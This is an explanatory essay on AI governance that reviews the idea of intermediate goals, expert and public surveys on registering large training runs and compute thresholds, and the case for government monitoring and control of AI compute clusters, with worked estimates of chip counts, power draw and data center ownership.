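# Intermediate goals in AI governance and the case for government oversight of compute

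## What intermediate goals are and why computing power matters

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Some people in the field worry mainly about catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its makers' control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. They share the broad aim of making such outcomes less likely. Legislators can't tell from this aim alone what to vote for, and foundations can't tell what to fund. An intermediate goal is more specific than the broad aim but more general than a particular law or project. One intermediate goal that has drawn unusual attention is giving governments the means to monitor and control large clusters of the chips that run AI.

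The usual definition comes from a survey that Michael Aird and Max Räuker ran in late 2022 and published in 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders. They defined an intermediate goal as any goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal" but "less specific and directly actionable than a particular intervention". An example of a high-level goal is reducing existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) from AI accidents. Their examples of intermediate goals, taken from global health and development, were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa. Nobody can improve literacy rates directly, but a ministry that adopts the goal knows to consider teachers and textbooks before roads.

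In AI governance, the broad aim might be to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. An intermediate goal that serves this aim is for governments to be able to see who is carrying out large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. A reporting rule is one intervention that serves this goal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes how President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Governments could still pursue the goal by other means, such as requiring cloud companies to report their biggest customers or keeping a registry of who holds which AI chips. The goal and the rule can also be judged separately.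 For example, someone might support the goal but think the 2023 rule was badly drafted.

### Why funders could not choose between goals

In AI governance, people disagree about whether reaching a given goal would help at all. The health examples don't raise this difficulty, because hardly anyone believes that more literacy would be bad for Sub-Saharan Africa. The argument there is about cost and method.

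Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that he wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He found it difficult to know which intermediate goals would "clearly increase the odds of eventual good outcomes". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might increase it by favoring AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and a less zero-sum politics, or it might leave too little time to work out safeguards. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for this problem of not knowing whether achieving a goal would help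 or harm.

He illustrated the effect of that uncertainty in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Suppose another $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Success is still twice as likely as harm, but the grant is worth half as much as the first. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected value is zero. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a funder willing to back long shots, which mostly fail by doing nothing, might still refuse to back a policy that could do harm.

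Open Philanthropy therefore spent much of its AI governance money on research into which goals were worth pursuing and on building a field of people who could pursue them later. It did support a few goals directly, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. It had no concrete list of goals it thought beneficial, because its expectations were still shifting.

In 2021 Muehlhauser was more pessimistic. After spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, he reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. The veterans did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to find an answer through research, and he cautioned newcomers that such work was very hard.

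A reader with experience helping governments make long-term decisions disagreed in a reply under the post, arguing that the work was neglected and probably quite tractable. The reader had seen very few of the things a serious attempt would have produced, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and maps of possible near-term futures. People at research organizations had repeatedly said that the job belonged to someone else. The reader had also found it fairly easy to come up with a goal, which was that the people with influence over AI be well equipped to make good decisions when it counts. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of this work existed but was not public, and that it had usually convinced only people who already sympathized with its conclusions. He added that even goals like the reader's lacked consensus, in some cases because people doubted that they would matter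 much.

The reader was right that a public list was missing. Open Philanthropy later commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, which covered 53 candidate goals and respondents' "theory of victory", their overall plan for how humanity could come through safely. But a list addresses only the neglect. Collecting opinions does not settle whether tighter rules at home would push AI development toward more careless countries, because that depends on how companies and states would react.

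In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that much had changed, and he listed twelve policies that he tentatively expected to help. Three of them act directly on hardware. The United States would require security features on cutting-edge chips, track those chips and require a license to bring large numbers of them together, and create ways to shut large clusters down quickly. He cautioned that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny and that any might prove harmful on closer analysis. He also disclosed an unpaid seat on the board of Anthropic, an AI developer that such rules would cover. The shift from 2020 to 2023 was therefore modest, from mostly being unable to tell what would help to offering best guesses. People still disagree on the larger picture. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* contains the complaint that they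 talk past each other, with plans that range from a Manhattan Project to beat China to shutting down AGI development altogether.

### Compute, chips and clusters

Hardware appears so often in these lists because AI developers need chips, which officials can count and sellers can withhold. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as well as skilled people to combine them. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate.

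Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is a rate, FLOP per second. The 2023 order set reporting thresholds for both, at 10^26 operations for training runs and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their peak speed and would need longer. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The largest runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of this year's International AI Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report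 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A model learns during training. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, as it processes vast amounts of text, images or other data. Training takes more FLOP when there are more weights or more data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services answer millions of people. Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute, and they cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of the company's workload.

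Governments can detect the training of a leading model much more easily than its later use, because training ties up thousands of chips at once. A single copy of the trained model can run on a relatively small amount of hardware, which would be extremely hard to find, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run it too. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need to supplement rules on how people use leading models with rules on how companies develop them.

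The chips that do this work are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, and AI researchers adopted them for training around 2010 to 2012. Google makes a rival type, the tensor processing unit. In policy debates, "AI chips" usually means the high-end versions that companies install in data centers, not the ones in gaming computers.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) distinguishes data centers from AI supercomputers, which news reports tend to treat as the same thing. A data center is the whole facility, made up of computer hardware and the power supply, cooling, network lines, backup systems and security that keep it running. A compute cluster is a group of computers inside the facility joined by fast connections. An AI compute cluster has large numbers of AI chips and particularly fast links between them. One data center may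 hold several clusters. Most data centers hold nothing that could train a large model, because they exist to run services such as online banking, email and video streaming.

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, of which only 335 to 1,325 had a power capacity above 10 megawatts, the size that could then host a major training run. Only a small fraction of those large sites contained a considerable AI cluster. A typical new 20-megawatt site could power about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, on the simple assumption that a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts.

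A rule for "data centers" would therefore fall mostly on businesses that have nothing to do with advanced AI. The 2023 order avoided this by applying its reporting threshold to clusters within a single data center that combine a speed of 10^20 operations per second with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Connection speed matters because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so poorly connected chips are much less useful for one. Pilz and Heim point out that AI clusters sit in much the same buildings and servers as ordinary ones and are hard to tell apart without knowing which chips they contain. So inspectors would still have to get inside or obtain the purchase records.

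Finding a cluster also doesn't establish who is using it. One company may own the building and another the computers, while a third rents computing time over the internet, usually without knowing where the machines are. Sastry and colleagues write that most AI development happens on rented chips, and that outside China the companies renting them out are mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that wants to know who carries out large training runs therefore needs information about customers as well as buildings.

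### Monitoring and control

Monitoring means knowing who owns large clusters, who uses them, and how much computation they use. Control means being able to grant or refuse permission in advance, limit the size of what someone may build or train, or stop a run that is already under way. "Compute oversight" covers both, and proposals often combine them. Muehlhauser lists tracking chips and licensing big clusters as a single item, though a person could easily accept the tracking and reject the license. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise places reports on data center use alongside official pre-approvals.

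Some proposals concern only information. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposes that governments invest in systematically measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society, arguing that officials lack timely and detailed facts. A government can want these facts without wanting to forbid anything. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Better information about rivals' compute might prevent a similar scare, although they concede that it could sometimes make a race worse.

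Licensing and reporting requirements also draw different objections. Critics of licensing warn that it could shut out smaller competitors, centralize power and let the biggest companies capture their regulator. A reporting requirement alone raises less concern about these problems and more about security and privacy. Government records of every large training run would be an obvious target for foreign and commercial spies, and careless inspection of what customers run on rented machines could expose private data.

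Control is hard to exercise without monitoring. If a law requires safety measures during training and a company ignores it, no court can impose a penalty until somebody finds out. *The Closing Window* (2026) presents monitoring as groundwork for restraining AI development. It argues that governments need to know when to step in, so they should require reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protect whistleblowers. But if a chip registry makes later licensing easier, people who fear licensing have a reason to oppose the registry too. Governments can also exercise some control with little monitoring. When the United States barred the sale of leading AI chips to Chinese organizations in October 2022, the ban itself did not show the US government what anyone did with the chips they already had.

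In Muehlhauser's arithmetic, a reporting rule probably carries a smaller chance of serious harm than a licensing regime, if only because it leaves companies free to proceed. Its benefit may be smaller too, since a report doesn't directly prevent anything if no official has the power to act on it. Someone who favors "monitoring and controlling" large clusters may have only monitoring or only control in mind.

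## What surveys show about support for compute oversight

People who call government oversight of compute a widely shared goal usually cite the 2022 survey by Aird and Räuker. The page announcing that survey contains no ratings, which weakens the citation. Other researchers have since published surveys with full results. In one, most experts agreed that companies should tell a government about large training runs, but they ranked the idea near the bottom of a long list. In another, experts disagreed about whether to base legal thresholds on compute.

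### The 2022 survey

For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Aird and Räuker sent a questionnaire in October and November 2022 to 229 people they had reason to believe knew about "longtermist" AI governance. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and many of them worry about human extinction for that reason. In total, 107 people (47%) responded. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and they could suggest others. They also described their theory of victory, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

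The results are in a separate folder, and readers are expected to follow a policy on sharing its contents. Readers initially had to request access, but Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because of a changed view of the risks and benefits and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users. It kept the sharing policy.

The announcement therefore can't be cited as evidence that respondents rated the monitoring or control of compute clusters either high or low.

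Even very favorable ratings would not establish that the goal is widely shared, because Aird and Räuker chose people for their knowledge of one school of thought. That made sense for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the survey and wanted advice from specialists. But people who have built careers around preventing an AI catastrophe are probably more willing than most to accept costly restrictions on AI. Their agreement would be weak evidence of support among machine learning researchers in general, and weaker evidence of support among officials or chip companies. More than half of the specialists invited did not answer, so a unanimous result would still have come from a minority of those invited.

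The question about funding also differs from a question about law, because support for funding a goal can be higher or lower than support for a law that would achieve it. Someone might support a grant for research on chip tracking because they don't yet know whether chip tracking is a good idea. Someone else might want mandatory reporting of training runs immediately but think the groups working on it have enough money.

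The results may also be out of date. The US ban on chip sales to China began in the month the survey opened, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, at the end of the survey period. In a later comment on the Rethink Priorities announcement, Aird wrote that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that had "majorly changed the landscape" of AI governance work, for example by opening opportunities for policy. He thought readers might notice some odd omissions. Respondents in 2022 were judging compute rules that few legislators had considered. Some may have become more supportive once governments took an interest, or warier once they saw actual drafts.

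### Registering large training runs

Before the survey, Lennart Heim (2021) wrote in *Transformative AI and Compute* that people in AI governance seemed to have more of a consensus on compute than on other matters. He described the shared aim as "restricting and regulating access to compute resources for less cautious actors", but added that the consensus did not extend to concrete policies. Heim, who later co-wrote the papers on compute and data centers discussed above, based this impression on initial research and conversations. He described the work as exploratory and gave no count of who agreed.

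His wording also leaves open who the less cautious actors are. An American official might think of Chinese companies, while a safety researcher might think of a careless developer in California. Both could agree with the sentence, but export controls would satisfy the official without monitoring of American companies. Some of the consensus Heim heard may have depended on leaving these actors unnamed.

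In spring 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, asked experts about a more specific proposal. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term means companies that aim to build AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

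One statement was that these companies should "register upcoming training runs above a certain size with an appropriate state actor". Of the 51 respondents, 40 agreed, 5 disagreed, 4 neither agreed nor disagreed, and 2 said they didn't know. On its own, this result looks like the consensus that people attribute to the 2022 survey.

But on average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given practice, and all 50 practices had a positive mean score. Registration ranked 43rd by mean score, and the share of respondents who disagreed with it was about double the average. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement across the list. If so, registration's rank among the practices is more useful than the 78% support it received.

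| Practice | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 98.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% | 1.90 |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 98.0% | 84.3% | 2.0% | 1.80 |
| Increase compute for the largest training runs only gradually | 80.4% | 39.2% | 3.9% | 1.16 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 78.4% | 37.3% | 9.8% | 1.06 |
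| Notify a state actor before releasing a powerful model | 72.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 |

Registration's exact rank deserves little weight. With so few respondents, the standard error of its score is 0.15, nearly as large as its gap to the practice three places below. The gap between registration and outside audits is 0.74, about five times the standard error, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

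Company employees were less supportive than others of telling the state in advance. Their mean score for registration was 0.87, compared with 1.00 in civil society and 1.64 among academics. For notifying a state actor before release, their mean was 0.55, compared with 1.00 in civil society and 1.45 among academics. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the academic and civil society groups had only 11 people each. Company employees scored the list as a whole higher than either of the other groups did, so a general dislike of safety measures is unlikely to explain their lower scores for these two practices.

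Agreement with the statement also does not amount to support for full compute oversight. Registration is a form of monitoring, and none of the 50 statements would let a government refuse permission for a training run or stop one. The statements describe what companies should do, so a respondent could favor voluntary registration and oppose a law requiring it. A statement on "know-your-customer" screening drew 87% agreement and no disagreement, but it concerned checks on people who use powerful models. Proposals for compute oversight would require similar checks by companies that rent out chips, which have different customers.

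Respondents could also suggest their own practices. One respondent proposed registration covering the amount of compute, the training data and the model's size, and one proposed caps on model size. These individual suggestions show that a few experts wanted to go further, but not how widely that view was shared.

The survey isn't fully independent of the circle that Aird and Räuker polled, because the field is small and a second survey of it will often reach some of the same people. Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, both then at Open Philanthropy, are among the 33 respondents who allowed GovAI to publish their names. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues thank Aird for his suggestions and acknowledge that their list probably favored experts they already knew.

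A different panel rated registration less favorably. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 46% agreed that registering large training runs in advance would be effective, which tied registration with one other measure for the lowest share. The figure was 42% for disruptions to critical sectors, 34% for harmful bias and discrimination, and 32% for harm to democratic processes. More experts, between 62% and 87% depending on the risk, thought that outside audits before release would be effective.

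Uuk and colleagues asked experts to assume that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and capable regulators would supervise them, so doubts about government competence should not explain the low scores. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure technically feasible. Many may have thought that an entry in a register doesn't stop anyone from doing harm. The experts scored each measure on its own effect, so the survey could easily undervalue groundwork for later control. But a supporter of compute oversight who makes this argument must also defend the later control, which the GovAI respondents were not asked about.

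The results of the two surveys are compatible. An expert may think that companies should register their training runs because it takes little effort and might be useful, while doubting that registration by itself would prevent much harm. Views like this would produce the pattern in the GovAI results, where agreement is common but strong agreement is much less common. Whether broad, mild support is worth more than strong support from a few experts depends on the plan it is meant to serve.

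### Where to draw the line

A registration rule has to specify which training runs it covers. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues specified only "a certain size". The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Experts agree much less about these thresholds.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed a broader group in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. The 166 participants came from business, government, universities and civil society in roughly similar numbers, so this survey is a better test of whether views are widely shared than a poll of longtermists.

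Of the 98 statements in the survey, the one that divided participants most was that "some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute". Responses to it had a standard deviation of 0.97. An even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement would have produced a standard deviation of about 2, so these experts were not sharply polarized. The next most divisive statement, on whether a dangerous capability should trigger a pause in development, scored 0.96. Compute thresholds were therefore among the most contested ideas in the survey, but the gap between first and second place was too small to matter much.

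Participants were divided partly by sector. One statement proposed using compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny, such as tests of what a model can do. Private-sector participants gave it a mean score of −0.17 on the same scale from −2 to 2, while everyone else gave it 0.79, the widest gap between the sectors that the researchers reported. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, but the companies that would have to comply appear unconvinced even by this proposal, which is about the mildest use a government could make of compute thresholds.

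Participants widely agreed that governments should not use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. They also leaned against a single compute threshold, with a mean score of −0.53. When asked about having at least two tiers, 13.7% said they didn't know, the highest share for any statement. Many of these experts seem not to have settled views on how a compute rule should work, two years after specialists rated compute goals for Open Philanthropy.

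A public consultation that ran alongside the survey drew 45 participants, who answered in their own words. Twenty-six argued that compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds sufficient by themselves, and four strongly opposed them. The most common complaint, from 25 participants, was that compute is an imperfect indicator of risk. Nineteen valued compute thresholds because officials can apply them before a company builds or releases a model. They all volunteered, so these counts don't measure public opinion, but the participants' answers help explain the split among the experts, which is mostly about how much to rely on compute thresholds.

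Schuett, Choi and colleagues didn't ask in their survey whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Someone who rejects compute thresholds could still support a registry of AI chips, which needs no estimate of how much compute a training run used. A government that requires reports on large training runs, however, must define "large", and the survey found experts divided on whether to define it by compute.

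### Who would do the overseeing

People's answers also depend on who would hold the power. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues speculated that registration scored poorly because respondents weren't sure which state actor would be appropriate, which the statement deliberately left open. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

Other evidence fits the suggestion. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents placed high trust in international bodies and little in militaries. Participants in the 2024 thresholds survey were similarly wary of concentrated authority. They firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (mean score −1.43), and they also leaned against leaving the job to governments alone (−0.42). They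 strongly agreed that thresholds should be enforceable and verifiable by outsiders.

Most Americans think it is important for someone to oversee advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organization as examples of a responsible entity.

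This is strong support for oversight in general, and supporters of compute oversight can reasonably cite it as a sign that the public would not reject their goal without considering it. It doesn't show that the public supports compute oversight itself, because the question didn't mention chips, data centers, training runs or any drawbacks. Respondents also cared about competition with other countries. About 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. A rule that slowed American developers could force a choice between oversight and US leadership. Respondents rated the two separately, so we can't tell which they would give up.

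Sargent and colleagues then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each drew moderate support. People who thought monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, somewhat more likely to choose the US government, and less likely to choose private firms.

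Sargent and colleagues treat these answers as preferences about oversight, but the question was about running AI systems, which is a different job from inspecting them. Someone might not want the US government to run the most powerful models and still want it to license the companies that do, much as people who don't want the government to run an airline expect it to inspect the planes. The result is better evidence of doubt about a government-run AI project than about a government register of compute.

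### Choosing goals by survey

A more basic objection is that a survey is the wrong way to find out which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. On this view, researchers should start from the desired end, such as avoiding human extinction, and reason back to what would have to happen first. They would test the candidate ideas for weak points, identify the main barriers, and gather information about the available options, including existing regulations. This could reveal new goals and overlooked problems.

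For compute, such reasoning might start with what officials would need to stop a dangerous training run. They would need information from chip owners or cloud companies while the run was under way, legal power to act on it within days, and some way to notice a developer who had split the run between several sites. Each step can fail, and a failure points to something worth working on. A questionnaire rating of "monitor large clusters" doesn't show what these steps are or where they might fail.

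The objection is right about discovering new goals, since people mostly rate what is on the list. Aird's remark about omissions shows how quickly a list can become outdated. He and Räuker did ask for further goals, but collecting suggestions does not test them. Their list has been useful as a catalog. One reader exploring the field called it a valuable compilation of ideas, and two training programs put the report on their reading lists.

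However, reasoning backward from final goals also has a poor record. The analyses that Muehlhauser described in 2021 mostly convinced people who already agreed with them. When arguments don't settle a question, it helps to know what informed people think and how much they disagree. The 2024 survey measured this for compute thresholds. Its results show anyone drafting a rule that companies will probably resist even a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny, and that nearly everyone will object to one used as the sole test of danger.

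The objection comes with a concession that surveys can create common knowledge. A researcher may privately favor compute oversight but stay quiet because she assumes her colleagues would think it extreme. If a survey shows that most of them agree with her, and they all know the others have seen it, they can start to act together, and a funder can back the work with less fear of being alone. This only works if people can see the numbers and repeat them to each other. The GovAI team published the full count of answers to every statement. The 2022 ratings came with a policy on sharing, which makes them much less suited to creating common knowledge, whatever the ratings are.

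## The case for government oversight of compute

The fullest argument that compute oversight would work comes from the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Five of its 19 authors were at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover, and the rest came mostly from universities and research institutes. They disagree about which policies would be desirable, but they all claim that governments can control advanced AI more effectively through compute than through any other input to its development.

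Government oversight of compute is useful only if the most capable models depend heavily on compute, since there is little point in controlling something developers can do without. Governments also have to be able to find compute and withhold it.

### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

From 2010 to 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of about 350 million. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, training compute grew about sixteenfold while each dollar bought about twice as much, so developers' spending per system must have grown roughly eightfold.

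AI developers spent money on compute because it made their models better. As compute, data and model size increase, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Scaling laws are less reliable for particular skills, such as solving math problems, which can improve suddenly. But the most capable general-purpose models have tended to be those trained with the most compute.

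Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients. One is detectability. A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields, needs permits and a lot of power, and can cost billions of dollars, while a new algorithm can fit on a single hard drive. Someone could put a cluster underground, as some owners of ordinary data centers have done, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

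Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging the chips. Two customers also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, nobody can withdraw an idea once it has been published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Quantifiability matters because regulators need something to measure. Officials can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. They have no comparable measure of talent. Citation counts favor older researchers and certain fields. Monitoring scientists also raises objections about freedom of thought and association that don't apply to monitoring servers.

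The fourth property is that the supply chain for compute is concentrated, whereas data comes from almost everywhere. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Nvidia's share of data center GPUs was also above 90%. New suppliers can't appear quickly, since the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

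Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, along with the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

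These ratings are judgments, and some are disputable. For example, companies increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, so "low" may understate how far they can exclude others. But defensible ratings would probably not put another ingredient ahead of compute.

The paper compares compute with uranium. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by tracking who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how people use it. Parts of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than the nuclear one. Some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59.

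Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has weaknesses. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. More seriously, someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and doesn't need a large cluster to train it, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs uranium. Oversight of compute therefore depends on developers keeping their weights secure.

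### What a training run leaves behind

A worked example shows how much evidence a training run produces. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size of a cluster that Amazon's cloud business had announced shortly before the paper appeared. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of this speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. The total is:

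20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use, but neither the run nor the cluster would have met the reporting thresholds in the 2023 executive order. The run falls short of 10^26 operations, and the cluster's peak speed of 2 × 10^19 operations per second is a fifth of the threshold for clusters. The developer would have had to train for about 145 days to cross the threshold for training runs.

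Each chip, including its share of the server, draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so the whole cluster draws about 25 megawatts, comparable to the consumption of some 20,000 American homes. Storage, networking and cooling need additional power. With the overheads in *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers, the site would need a capacity of around 35 to 40 megawatts.

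The developer or its cloud provider must first buy 2,500 servers with eight chips each, and the sellers will have records of the orders. The site needs an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment, which usually stands beside the building or on its roof. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which local governments often publish. If the developer rents the chips, the provider has to track their use to charge for it. This run would take 43 million chip-hours, which would cost about $240 million at $5.60 per chip-hour, the 2023 price that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

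Epoch AI's analysts have shown that outsiders can use physical evidence to locate data centers and estimate their capacity. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized the company's style of building. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

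The 20,000-chip cluster would be fairly easy to miss this way. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to discover, and its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Satellite images also often leave it unclear who is using a site. A government could do better because it can demand sales and billing records, which would help more than satellite images in detecting a cluster of this size.

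### Who owns the chips now

The largest sites have since grown far beyond 20,000 chips. The table shows the five with the most power in Epoch AI's ranking and gives their computing capacity as the number of H100s that would provide the same peak speed.

| Data center | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
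| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

All of these are estimates. About 80% of the time, Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first in November and projected that another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

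Colossus 2 has about 74 times the capacity of the cluster in the example. If all of it worked as a single machine at the same utilization, it could complete the 90-day run in about 29 hours, though an owner may divide a site among many users and jobs. A gigawatt site is much harder to hide than a 25-megawatt one, but officials would have far less time to notice and stop a run of a given size.

The equipment needed for a given amount of compute is also shrinking. At Colossus 2's efficiency of about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 20,000-chip cluster would need only 17 megawatts. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten.

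Ownership has become more concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate doesn't capture every chip, but a regulator with the cooperation of these five companies would still see most of the total. Nvidia's sales are similarly concentrated. Its top four or five customers provided about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures.

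Governments own a much smaller share of this hardware than they once did. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of large AI clusters rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Companies are less likely to publish details of their machines, so the real shift may be larger. When governments and universities owned most of the leading clusters, officials could learn a lot by asking their own agencies. Now they depend on what companies disclose, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

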